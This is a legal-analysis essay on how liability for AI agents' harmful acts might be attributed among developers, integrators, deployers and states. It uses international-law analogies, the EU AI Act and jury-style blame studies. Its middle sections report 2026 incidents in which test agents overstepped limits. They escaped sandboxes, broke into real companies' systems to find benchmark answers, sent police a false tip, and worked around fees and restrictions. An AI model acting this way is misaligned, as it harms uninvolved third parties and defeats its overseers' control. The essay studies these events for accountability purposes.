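If a court attributed the original break-in to both the retailer and the integrator, the closest rule for states would be Article 47 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). When several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, an injured state may invoke the responsibility of each, but it may not recover more than its loss. The article does not set the responsible states' shares, and it leaves open any claims they have against one another.

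Article 47 fits overall control better than due diligence, under which the retailer and the integrator would each have committed a separate wrong.

Under Article 16, a state that helps another state commit a wrongful act is responsible for its own assistance if it knew the circumstances of the act, and if the act would also have been wrongful had the helper committed it. *State Responsibility for the Unlawful Conduct of Armed Groups* (Eatwell, 2019) also discusses the causal link required between the help and the wrong. By analogy, an integrator could be responsible for aiding the retailer if it knew that the agent was breaking into suppliers' systems and kept its access running. Knowing only that agents sometimes misbehave would probably not be enough. The act must also be wrongful for both parties. This requirement should cause less trouble for companies, which are often bound by the same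 laws against computer intrusion, than for states, which may have signed different treaties.

A more basic difficulty is that Article 16 applies only when the party being helped commits a wrong. If the break-in is not the retailer's act, the integrator has only helped a piece of software, which cannot commit a legal wrong. Rules on assistance can therefore add to rules on attribution but cannot replace them.

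Eatwell agrees that effective control lets states that sponsor armed groups escape responsibility, but she argues against using overall control to solve the problem. She would instead extend responsibility for complicity to these states, drawing on existing duties not to encourage or facilitate certain acts. A similar rule for companies would be fairer to an integrator than overall control, because the integrator would answer for knowingly facilitating the break-in and not for everything the agent did. But unlike an armed group, an AI agent cannot commit the underlying crime, so a legislature would still have to decide what counts as the wrong.

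### Who pays if the integrator is insolvent

Suppose a court finds all three firms liable and sets their shares of the €400,000 at 50% (€200,000) for the integrator, 30% (€120,000) for the retailer and 20% (€80,000) for the developer. The integrator is insolvent and has no insurance.

Each firm owes only its own share under proportionate liability, but under joint and several liability the supplier can recover the whole sum from any firm, which can then claim contributions from the others. The solvent firms' final payments depend on whether the court divides between them the share the integrator cannot pay. If the court divides it in proportion to their own shares, the retailer pays another €120,000 and the developer another €80,000.

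| Rule | Retailer pays | Developer pays | Supplier bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate shares | €120,000 | €80,000 | €200,000 |
| Joint and several, with the missing share divided | €240,000 | €160,000 | €0 |
| Joint and several, missing share not divided, supplier sues the retailer | €320,000 | €80,000 | €0 |
| Joint and several, missing share not divided, supplier sues the developer | €120,000 | €280,000 | €0 |

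According to Gabison and Xian, American courts may divide liability by each provider's contribution to the harm, but are reluctant to do so because the contributions are hard to estimate. When courts cannot separate the causes, they hold the providers jointly and severally liable. Gabison and Xian therefore advise the firms to agree in their contracts on how to divide liability. Such a contract would not help much here, because an insolvent integrator could pay very little of the compensation it had promised.

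Joint and several liability seems fairer to the supplier, which had no say in who built the agent. The retailer chose the integrator and could have asked for proof of insurance. The argument is weaker against the developer, which may have thousands of customers and could end up paying three and a half times its share. A rule that divides the integrator's unpaid share among the firms that can pay limits the developer's overpayment without leaving the supplier to bear the loss.

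The choice of test can matter more than how liability is divided. If the retailer alone were liable on the organ view, it would owe the full €400,000 and could not share it with another solvent firm unless it had a separate claim against the developer.

### When a downstream firm becomes the provider

The European Union's AI Act assigns regulatory duties along the supply chain differently, placing the main ones on the "provider". *Article 25*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. The developer is therefore the provider of the model. The integrator is the provider of the purchasing agent if it sells the agent under its own brand, and the retailer is a deployer.

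Article 25 can turn a downstream firm into a provider, but only of a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens in three situations:

- The firm puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system so that the system becomes high-risk.

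Buying garden chairs is not one of the Act's high-risk uses, so the retailer would not become the provider even if it put its logo on the agent. It could become one if it used the same agent to rank job applicants, because recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list. The retailer might then have a provider's duties for a system it did not build and does not understand. The Act partly addresses this by requiring the original provider to cooperate closely with the new one and give it the necessary information, as Blue Note Logic's *Responsibilities along the AI value chain* explains. Firms that only rebrand a system can also assign the duties differently by contract, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*.

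These rules depend on what a firm has changed, but a firm can change an agent's purpose without gaining any control over its model. They also cover who must comply with the Act, but not who should compensate the supplier. Their details are still unsettled. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that legislators have postponed compliance with the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028, and that in June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the value chain and on substantial modification.

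Released weights create a further gap. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that a firm does not become the provider of a general-purpose model every time it modifies one. If the change does not produce a new model, neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify who must ensure that the modification complies. The integrator could train the model to bargain harder, and the documentation might still describe its earlier behavior.

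### How the public divides the blame

Jurors and voters may judge such cases in ways that match none of the tests. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied these judgments in five online experiments with British and American participants. Each participant read a short story about a person, an AI system and the hacking of accounts at a fictional bank, then rated each party from 0 to 100 on several questions, including how far it had caused the loss and how much blame it deserved.

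In the first experiment, 50 people read that a user had told the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had chosen hacking by itself. On average, they rated the AI 80 for causation and the user 42. The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided. When the user had ordered the hacking, the user scored 82 and the AI 62. When the AI chose the method, the AI scored about 80 and the user 51. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference.

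The third experiment reversed the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a person decided to hack the bank. Participants gave the person a causation score of 93, well above the AI's score for the same decision. They apparently judged people more severely than machines, though they were quite willing to blame a machine.

The fourth experiment is the most relevant to supply chains because it added a developer. In the first version, the user ordered the hacking, and the developer had found during testing that the system could help attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the second, the AI chose hacking as the method, the developer had not tested the system properly, and the user had gone shopping and left it unsupervised. Eighty-one people rated the first version and 78 rated the second.

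| Party | Causation, user ordered the hacking | Blame, user ordered the hacking | Causation, AI chose the hacking | Blame, AI chose the hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 86 | 88 | 38 | 36 |
| AI system | 54 | 49 | 73 | 68 |
| Developer | 78 | 78 | 82 | 82 |

Participants blamed the developer heavily in both versions, although the developer was far from the hacking and did not intend it. Carro and Lagnado think this counts against the idea of a responsibility gap. The finding does suggest that the public will readily blame a human being, but Matthias and Sparrow asked whether such blame would be fair, which a survey cannot settle. The developer in the stories had also behaved badly each time, so the experiment does not show how people would judge a careful one.

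These judgments have some legal relevance because, as Carro and Lagnado note, decisions about legal causation often rely on common sense. A jury that has to identify the cause of a loss may reason much as the participants did. The results are less relevant to attribution, which can make a firm responsible for an act it did not cause in the ordinary sense, and they don't show whether a firm owed the supplier a duty. The scores also can't be used as percentages for dividing damages. When the AI chose the hacking, the three causation scores add up to 193, and 73 of those points are assigned to the AI, which cannot pay.

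The last experiment divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the system chose the method, the tool scored 78 for causation and the model 69. The story did not mention which companies had made the two pieces of software, so these scores do not show whether people would hold an integrator more responsible than a developer.

Describing the AI in two parts also reduced the user's causation score from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing in both versions. Mentioning the developer's failure reduced the score from 51 to 38, even though that version added that the user had left the AI alone. A retailer's lawyers could exploit this effect before a jury by describing every component and supplier behind the agent, without showing that the retailer had any less control.

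## Whether a principal answers for an agent that disregards its instructions

Suppose the retailer in the garden chair case had told its purchasing agent to enter a supplier's systems only through the ordering page, and the agent broke into the pricing system anyway. The five positions disagree about this case too. The instruction would protect the retailer under some of them and make no difference under others.

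### The Commission on ignored instructions

The International Law Commission considered the problem in its commentary on Article 8. It imagined people who are carrying out a state's lawful instructions and do something that breaks both those instructions and the state's international obligations. A court should then ask whether what they did was "really incidental to the mission" or plainly outside it. As a general rule, a state does not bear the risk that people who are not its organs will carry out its lawful instructions unlawfully. But if they acted under the state's effective control, their conduct remains attributable to it even if they ignored particular instructions. (For the state's own organs, Article 7 makes disobedience irrelevant without any proof of control.)

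The difference depends on what connects the state to the act. Suppose a ministry hires a haulage firm to take food to a besieged town, and the drivers rob a farm on the way. Only the ministry's instructions connect it to the drivers, and those instructions covered the delivery, not the robbery. If army officers had been directing the convoy by radio, including the stop at the farm, a written order against theft would not relieve the ministry of responsibility.

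By analogy, if the retailer only gave the agent a task, it hardly needs the ban, because breaking into a pricing system clearly goes beyond buying chairs. If the employee had stayed at work and steered the agent through the whole break-in, the act would be the retailer's despite the ban. The overall control test also covers disobedience, because the *Tadić* judges reasoned from the rule for state organs, which makes a state answer even for conduct that contradicts its orders. Under due diligence, the ban is a precaution, and its value depends on how reliably agents of that kind obey.

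The Commission's general rule seems fair in the haulage case, because the farmer can still sue the drivers. The supplier cannot sue an agent, so it bears the risk if the retailer does not. A principal would also have little reason to check whether a ban had any effect if it could avoid responsibility just by writing one sentence in a prompt.

### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. Most of the tests were hacking exercises, which developers use to find out how dangerous a model could be. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, the agent must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden data.

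Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) in July. In September it added a fourth incident and revised its explanation of the others. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published in October, covers less serious conduct, some of it on government websites. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and later published a technical report on the causes.

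| Incident | Who held which role | What the agents had been told | What they did | What the company blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hacking exercises | Anthropic developed the models and set the task; an outside firm, Irregular, built the test environment | That they were in a simulation without internet access; nothing about which systems were off limits | Entered real organisations' systems in four incidents | In July, mainly an operational failure; in September, also biased reasoning and recklessness |
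| Anthropic's web test | Anthropic held every role | To invent and perform tasks on random web pages, subject to a list of prohibitions | Sent the police a false tip about a murder | "Persistence" in most of the cases in its October report |
| OpenAI's hacking exercises | OpenAI held every role | To find and exploit weaknesses in test software, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet | Left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers | Impossible tasks, persistence, messages between agents, and training that had rewarded similar conduct |

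Meta and Google made similar admissions about models they had developed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions Meta's admission, which concerned testing before release. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google had confirmed its Gemini model had hacked three companies.

### Did the agents disobey?

The agents in Anthropic's hacking exercises did not disobey an instruction. Anthropic had told them to attack a target and had not limited where they could look for the flag. It now thinks they would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. In one incident, the exercise's invented company shared its name with a real one, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. This is like hired men raiding the wrong house. They were hired to raid a house, so a court could treat the mistake as incidental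 to their mission.

The Commission's general rule supports the opposite conclusion, because the order was lawful. Anyone may ask a contractor to break into a practice machine, and would not normally bear the risk that the contractor breaks into something else. But Anthropic had also told the models something false. They were not supposed to have internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. A film director who tells stunt drivers that a car park is closed to the public can hardly complain that they exceeded their instructions if they wreck a stranger's car there.

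Anthropic's later findings make the models look less like agents that were simply misinformed. In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the simulation. It then reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence, and by September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated. The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. In the reruns, clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

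A stunt driver who sees a family in the car and drives on becomes responsible for what he does next. A model cannot take on responsibility in that way, so the revised diagnosis does not make Anthropic any less responsible. It does suggest that Anthropic may have trained the model badly, as well as failing to check the connection. The reruns of Opus 4.7 give more reason to think that clear instructions help. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often, so leaving limits out of the original prompt looks like a serious mistake.

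OpenAI's agents went further from their task. The exercise, called ExploitGym, was supposed to measure whether a model could find and exploit a weakness by itself, but the agents went looking for the solutions in Hugging Face's systems. Breaking into another company's systems to find the solutions was not incidental to the task. Nobody at OpenAI directed the intrusion, and by the company's account nobody there connected it with OpenAI's tests until a week after it had ended. Applied literally, the rules for militias would therefore not attribute the intrusion to OpenAI.

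OpenAI's findings about its training are a reason to resist that result. In one training run, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, particularly when the proper tools were missing or broken, and some received a positive reward after doing so. If a government forbids its militia to loot but pays looters a bonus, a court should give the ban little weight. OpenAI's case is importantly different because it did not mean to reward the probing. But it chose the training, and a court deciding what a principal authorised should consider the behaviour it rewarded as well as its written instructions.

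The setting also made disobedience more likely. OpenAI reports that 198 of the exercise's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also let some agents reason far more than its customers can, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to go out of bounds. A manager who gives a clerk an impossible target and unlimited overtime has not ordered the clerk to cheat, but should foresee that the clerk might.

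Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent police a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Filling in forms is an obvious way to perform a task on a web page, so it would be difficult to argue that the model had gone clearly beyond its mission. A detailed list of prohibitions may even weaken a principal's case, because whatever it leaves out looks permitted.

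Other conduct in the October report is closer to real disobedience. Anthropic defines "persistence" as working around a restriction instead of stopping when a task cannot be completed as given (quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude, in one case, queried a state agency's database without paying its fee. The agency, not the principal, had set that restriction. A principal that sends an agent to collect data has not obviously authorised it to avoid paying, but one that keeps the data would find it harder to disown the method.

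### One company in every role

These arguments about instructions would matter much more if the companies could blame someone else. OpenAI trained the models, connected them to their tools and set them the exercise, then publicly named them as the intruders. If it disowned the break-in, no other principal would be left to answer for it. When one company holds every role, attribution is easy, and any dispute will be about whether the company took enough care and what it owes the people affected.

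How much OpenAI knew beforehand makes it harder to argue that it took enough care. In May, an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in the same kind of exercise, and the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised server offline and began to tighten its controls. It resumed the exercises on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

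This is a stronger case than the one against Albania in *Corfu Channel*, because OpenAI has published what its staff knew. The causal link is also unusually direct, since agents cannot break into anything once their exercise has ended. OpenAI could reply that the weakness the agents used in July was previously unknown, and that it had already repaired the earlier ones. That would answer a claim that OpenAI did nothing, but not a claim that it restarted too soon.

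Anthropic had less warning. Neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July, so a court would have to decide whether they should have found it sooner. Anthropic lists measures that might have helped, such as checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the tests as they ran. It also wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That approach is sensible, but it falls well short of adopting the intrusions as Anthropic's own acts under a rule like Article 11, and it would not prevent Anthropic from asking Irregular to share the cost. Because Irregular built the environment, this case raises some of the same difficulties as an agent with several makers.

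The companies' published responses mostly concern stopping the conduct and preventing more of it. OpenAI deactivated the research model that drove most of the intrusion and admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders access to OpenAI's models. Anthropic stopped its hacking exercises on the day it found signs of the problem, and in October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The Philadelphia police heard about the false tip only on 7 October and called the delay "unacceptable". A spam filter, rather than Anthropic, had kept detectives from spending time on the tip.

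Public authorities have also focused on the companies' own conduct. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios. Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases involving government websites. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was asking both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the AI Act's research exemption covered such testing. If those lawyers are right, the companies may have breached no duty under the Act, even though nobody doubts that the agents were theirs.

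### Laws against blaming the machine

A company facing a lawsuit could still argue that the AI decided on the harmful act by itself. California removed that argument with Assembly Bill 316, signed in October 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026. Under the law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This covers developers, integrators, deployers and users, so none of the firms in the garden chair case could use the argument if the supplier sued in California.

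Utah adopted a narrower rule in 2024, covering only the consumer protection laws that one state agency enforces. A business accused of breaking those laws cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or committed the act. Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would have failed under either law.

AB 316 does not make anybody liable. It allows other defences, and evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of any other person or entity. The supplier would still have to prove, for example, that the integrator was careless to leave the code tool unrestricted and that this led to the loss. The retailer could show that a stranger had taken over the agent, or that the integrator was more to blame. A negligence claim against three careful firms would normally fail.

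A retailer may not defend itself by arguing that the agent itself chose to break in, but it may argue that no reasonable retailer would have expected a purchasing agent to do so. The second argument relies on much the same facts, but it concerns foreseeability in negligence. The disclosures of 2026 have made it harder to argue, since anyone who deploys an agent can now read about such conduct. It is still available because the agents that did the most damage were taking part in hacking exercises without their usual safeguards, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

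Similarly, the retailer could not use its ban on break-ins to argue that an agent that ignored the ban was the sole cause of the loss, but it could offer the ban as evidence that it had been careful. This rule seems better for software than the Commission's, because the court has to ask whether the ban was a reasonable precaution. Under the organ rule, the ban would not affect whether the break-in counted as the retailer's act.

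AB 316 probably also affects how a jury divides fault. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's survey readily blamed the AI, but the law lets a defendant point to the fault of another "person or entity", and an AI system is not a legal person. A Californian jury should therefore divide all the fault among people and companies, though courts have yet to settle the details.

Some claims require intention, which AB 316 does not supply. American federal law lets the victim of a computer intrusion sue a person who intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's staff intended their agents to attack test software, and there is no indication that any of them intended an attack on Hugging Face. A court would have to treat the agents' apparent purpose as the company's intention, and a Californian rule about defences cannot settle that for a federal claim. Negligence would be the more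 natural claim. (Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, so a lawsuit seems unlikely.)

### When a government runs the agent

A state would also find it difficult to blame the machine. The nearest excuse in the Articles on State Responsibility is force majeure, which covers an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control that makes it materially impossible to comply with a duty. The Commission gives the example of bad weather that drives a state's aircraft into another country's airspace. The excuse fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation, alone or together with other factors, or if the state had assumed the risk. A government that gives an agent hacking tools and an internet connection will usually have helped cause the situation or assumed the risk.

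A state's intentions may still matter when a court decides whether the state breached a particular duty. In January 2020 Iran's armed forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board. Iran called it human error but did not deny that its forces had fired the missiles. In 2023 Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain sued Iran at the International Court of Justice under a treaty on offences against aircraft committed "unlawfully and intentionally". Whether anyone acted intentionally therefore matters to their claim, but it does not affect whether the shooting counts as Iran's act.

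The rules of state responsibility bear directly on a British case from 2026, because a government body was running the AI agents involved. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, was conducting hacking exercises when some of the agents acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. Willison (2026) quotes its technical paper, which counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts between 25 and 28 July. The paper reports that the agents' attempts were unsuccessful and, as far as the institute knows, caused no real harm.

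One of the models was Claude Mythos 5, so the developer was a private company and the deployer was a state. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of the 43 runs covered. The model's task was to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. Unlike in Anthropic's own exercises, the internet connection was deliberate. Anthropic describes the actions as having "impacted real people and organizations", which sounds more serious than the institute's account, though an unsuccessful attempt can still take up its target's time and cause worry.

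The institute belongs to a government department, so what its staff do at work is the conduct of the United Kingdom, and there is no need to compare it to the sponsor of a militia. If Gaeta and Haataja are right that software without legal personality is a tool, the agents' actions were also the United Kingdom's conduct, even though nobody had authorised them. Someone who rejected that view could still treat the staff's decision to run the exercise with an open connection as the United Kingdom's conduct.

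It is much less clear that Britain breached a duty to any other state. The British government has said since 2018 that it sees no specific rule against violating another state's sovereignty online, beyond the ban on coercive intervention in its affairs, and an agent hunting for a flag is not trying to coerce anybody. France treats another state's unauthorised entry into its computer systems as a possible breach of sovereignty, but a failed attempt to get in would be hard to bring under that rule too. If one of the agents had shut down a foreign hospital's computers, there would have been a serious argument about which duty Britain had broken. On the tool view, Britain could not have disowned the act by pointing out that the exercise was supposed to stay inside a simulated network.

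## Whether control can be proved, and whether the tests reward having little of it

A government that runs its own AI agents has little chance of denying responsibility for them. A company can do so more easily if its liability depends on control, because it can choose how closely to supervise its agents. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) raises this problem for the law of agency, quoting the legal writer Matthew Oliver. Oliver points out that the more autonomous an agent is, the less likely the principal is to be liable for its torts. If courts applied that rule to software, operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate".

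Governments can also exploit a strict test of control, by directing their militias less closely. But the militias may then stop serving the government's aims, whereas a company that stops monitoring its AI agent mostly saves money.

Invented figures for the garden chair case show the effect. Suppose that supervising the purchasing agent would cost the retailer €30,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a €400,000 break-in from 10% to 2%. The expected loss would fall from €40,000 to €8,000, and this €32,000 reduction is more than supervision would cost. The table adds the cost of supervision to the damages the retailer should expect to pay. It assumes that the retailer has effective control only if it supervises the agent.

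| Rule | Yearly cost if the retailer supervises | Yearly cost if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Effective control | €38,000 | €0 |
| Liability for carelessness | €30,000 | €40,000 |
| Strict liability | €38,000 | €40,000 |

Under the effective control test, the retailer saves €38,000 a year by not supervising the agent, and its suppliers bear the whole risk. The overall control test is harder for the retailer to escape, because it would still pay for the agent and plan its purchases. A developer could make itself less likely to meet that test by releasing its model's weights. The objection that the tests reward having little control does not apply to the organ rule, because supervision does not affect attribution under that rule.

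### Ability and resources

Kolt would allocate liability according to how able each party was to prevent the harm and what resources it has to remedy it. A court would consider what the party knew about the agent, for example from safety tests, and whether it could change the agent's design or operation. It would also consider the party's money and technical expertise. The integrator in the garden chair case could not protect itself from liability by ignoring the agent, because it could still have restricted the tool for running code.

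This approach weakens the incentive to stay ignorant but does not remove it. If access to test results makes a developer more liable, the developer may prefer not to test. A court could hold that a developer able to run the tests could have prevented the harm, but the court would then be judging the developer by what the developer should have known.

Resources are a sensible guide to who can compensate the supplier, but a company is not more responsible for a break-in because it is rich. Companies could also move risky work into subsidiaries with few assets. The two criteria can conflict, and Kolt offers no formula for weighing them. For example, an insolvent integrator may have had the best chance of preventing the break-in but be unable to pay for it.

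### Other ways to close the loophole

One reply is to count control that a party could have exercised. *Treaty-Following AI* comes close to this when it treats the ability to stop an agent as effective control. The retailer would then answer for the break-in even though its employee had gone home. But several companies could have stopped the agent, so a court would have to decide which of them should have been watching. It could reasonably choose a retailer that bought an agent with an approval setting and switched the setting off. The court would then be asking what a careful retailer would have done, which in effect imposes a duty of care.

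A legislature could impose that duty openly. Kolt points to the American *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of the law, under which principals are liable for harm caused by their own carelessness in selecting, training, retaining or supervising an agent. Under such a rule, leaving the purchasing agent alone for a weekend would be evidence against the retailer instead of a defence. Kolt also cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that nobody should owe less care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one.

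Kolt raises two concerns about the duty. It covers only foreseeable harm, and he is unsure that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict. The *Restatement* also sets a higher standard for agents with special skills. If the law did the same for specialised AI agents, he fears, companies such as OpenAI and Google might avoid building them and leave the work to firms with less money, whose products would be less safe.

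Strict liability removes the advantage of not supervising an agent, since the retailer pays whether or not anyone was watching. It also makes a careful retailer pay for the break-ins that supervision fails to prevent, which cost €8,000 a year in the example. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) objects that this exposure may deter companies from using agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure it. Even under strict liability, the supplier still has to prove whose agent it was, and the paper adds that ordinary legal processes will struggle to follow the evidence to the person who should be liable.

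### What international courts require as proof

In *Bosnian Genocide*, the International Court of Justice applied its strictest standard of proof, "fully conclusive" evidence, both to charges of exceptional gravity and to attribution. Bosnia therefore had to meet a demanding test of control and prove its case with an unusually high degree of certainty. For the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide, the Court required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of that allegation.

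The Court had taken a similar view in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). Britain's claim that Yugoslav ships laid the mines with Albania's connivance relied mainly on a naval officer named Kovacic. He said he had seen mines being loaded onto two ships at Sibenik, which left a few days before the explosions and returned a few days after. The judges found that this evidence was not certain enough for so grave a charge.

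They were more flexible about whether Albania had known of the mines. They reasoned that a victim often cannot obtain direct proof of what happened in another state's territory, because that state has exclusive control there. The victim should therefore be allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Such evidence carries special weight when a series of connected facts leads to a single conclusion, but the inference must leave no room for reasonable doubt.

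In *Corfu Channel*, the Court's experts calculated that laying the minefield had taken at least two hours and that the minelayers had passed within about 500 metres of the shore. On a moonless night in January 1949, the experts sailed a small motor ship without lights to test what a look-out could have noticed. Observers at a monastery where Albania had kept a look-out post heard the ship clearly and could see it up to about 1,900 metres away.

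Albania's behaviour after the explosions also counted against it. It protested strongly about the British minesweepers but not about the minefield, although laying mines there without its permission would have seriously violated its sovereignty. It also opened no investigation, whereas Greece appointed a commission of inquiry at once. The judges thought this hard to reconcile with Albania not knowing about the mines. One judge dissented, doubting that indirect evidence could ever make one state responsible to another (*Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov*).

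In *Armed Activities* (2022), the International Court of Justice went further and reversed the burden of proof on one issue. Uganda had occupied Ituri, a district in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, during the 1998–2003 war. In 2005 the Court held that Uganda had breached its duty as an occupier to prevent abuses there, including those by rebel groups acting on their own account. The two governments could not agree on reparations, so the Court had to decide which losses Uganda's breach had caused.

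Uganda relied on *Bosnian Genocide*, where Bosnia was denied compensation because it could not show that Serbia's efforts would have prevented the killings. The Court refused to follow that reasoning in a case of occupation. It held that Uganda had to prove its failure had *not* caused a particular injury in Ituri, or it might owe reparation. According to the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ’s Armed Activities Reparations Judgment*, the Congolese government first had to produce enough evidence that the injury had occurred. Outside Ituri, that government kept the ordinary burden of proof, although the war had made evidence hard to find.

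### A victim without the logs

The supplier that lost €400,000 can see little beyond its own server's records, which may show when the intruder arrived, which account it used and what it did to the prices. The three firms hold the remaining records. Kolt notes that developers can also read an agent's intermediate reasoning, though this may not reflect how the agent reached its decision. The rules from international courts don't bind a national court hearing the supplier's claim, but a legislature or judge could borrow from them.

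The standard of proof in *Bosnian Genocide* would be the worst one for the supplier, and there is little reason to adopt it. Genocide is among the gravest findings a court can make against a government, whereas a finding that a retailer's software broke into a website mainly costs the retailer money. Civil courts normally require only that a fact be more likely true than not.

*Corfu Channel* offers a better way to prove whose agent it was and what its principals knew. If the intrusion came from the integrator's servers, through the retailer's account, ten minutes after the retailer's employee ordered the chairs, a court could infer that the purchasing agent was responsible unless the firms produced records showing otherwise. But the *Corfu Channel* rule depended on exclusive control, and three firms share control of this agent, so each could say that another holds the decisive records. The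 rule would work best if the court applied it to each firm separately, for the records that only that firm could have kept.

The Ituri rule would help the supplier with causation but not with proving carelessness, because the Court reversed the burden only after it had found Uganda in breach. If the supplier showed that the integrator had carelessly left the code tool unrestricted, the integrator would have to prove that the break-in would have happened anyway. The integrator could try to do so by rerunning the agent with the tool restricted, which the supplier cannot do.

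An occupier's duty of vigilance also comes from its power over a whole territory, and no software company has such power over its customers. The closest equivalent is a company that runs an agent on its own servers and alone can monitor it. A developer that has released its model's weights is more like Uganda outside Ituri, and it would be unfair to make the developer explain events it could not observe.

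Another part of the 2022 judgment might help when one flawed model causes small harms to many people. The International Court of Justice did not require the Congolese government to identify every victim or damaged building. It was willing to award overall sums based on reasonable estimates, following other tribunals that had accepted weaker proof of mass injuries and reduced the compensation to allow for the uncertainty. A thousand people whose employers received mistaken emails might accept less compensation if they did not each have to prove their case in full.

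A government has better means of obtaining a company's records than a furniture supplier does. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, according to Blycha and colleagues. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that its public statements about safety were misleading. The case may show how much of a laboratory's internal evidence a determined claimant can bring before a court.

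### Registries and certificates

Several groups have proposed ways to link an agent's acts to a person before anyone has to go to court. Investigators eventually traced the break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI, but Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that future attacks may be harder to trace. In the system they describe, a principal registers an agent with a third party and the agent receives a pseudonymous identifier. Like a car's licence plate, the identifier reveals little on its own, but a victim could ask the registry to trace it. A neutral body could hold the sensitive details and release them through legal process if the agent caused harm.

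Businesses could decide how much identification to demand. A shop might ignore the identifier for a small purchase, while a bank might require proof that the agent had authority to make a large transfer. Such checks would keep unregistered agents out of some important activities, but would do less to stop an agent from exploiting a flaw in a website that doesn't require identification.

Blycha and colleagues also want a registry that ties each agent to one or more legal persons. They point out that existing technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent.

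*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented home network. A user lets an AI assistant speed up the internet connection, and the assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody will admit to running the one that approved the arrangement.

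Arbel and colleagues call the link between an agent's act and a human principal "thin identity". "Thick identity" means telling the agents themselves apart, so that the law could give them incentives directly. They propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", owned by identifiable people and run by AI agents. The owners would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. Any act that carried the certificate would be traceable to the owners, who could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

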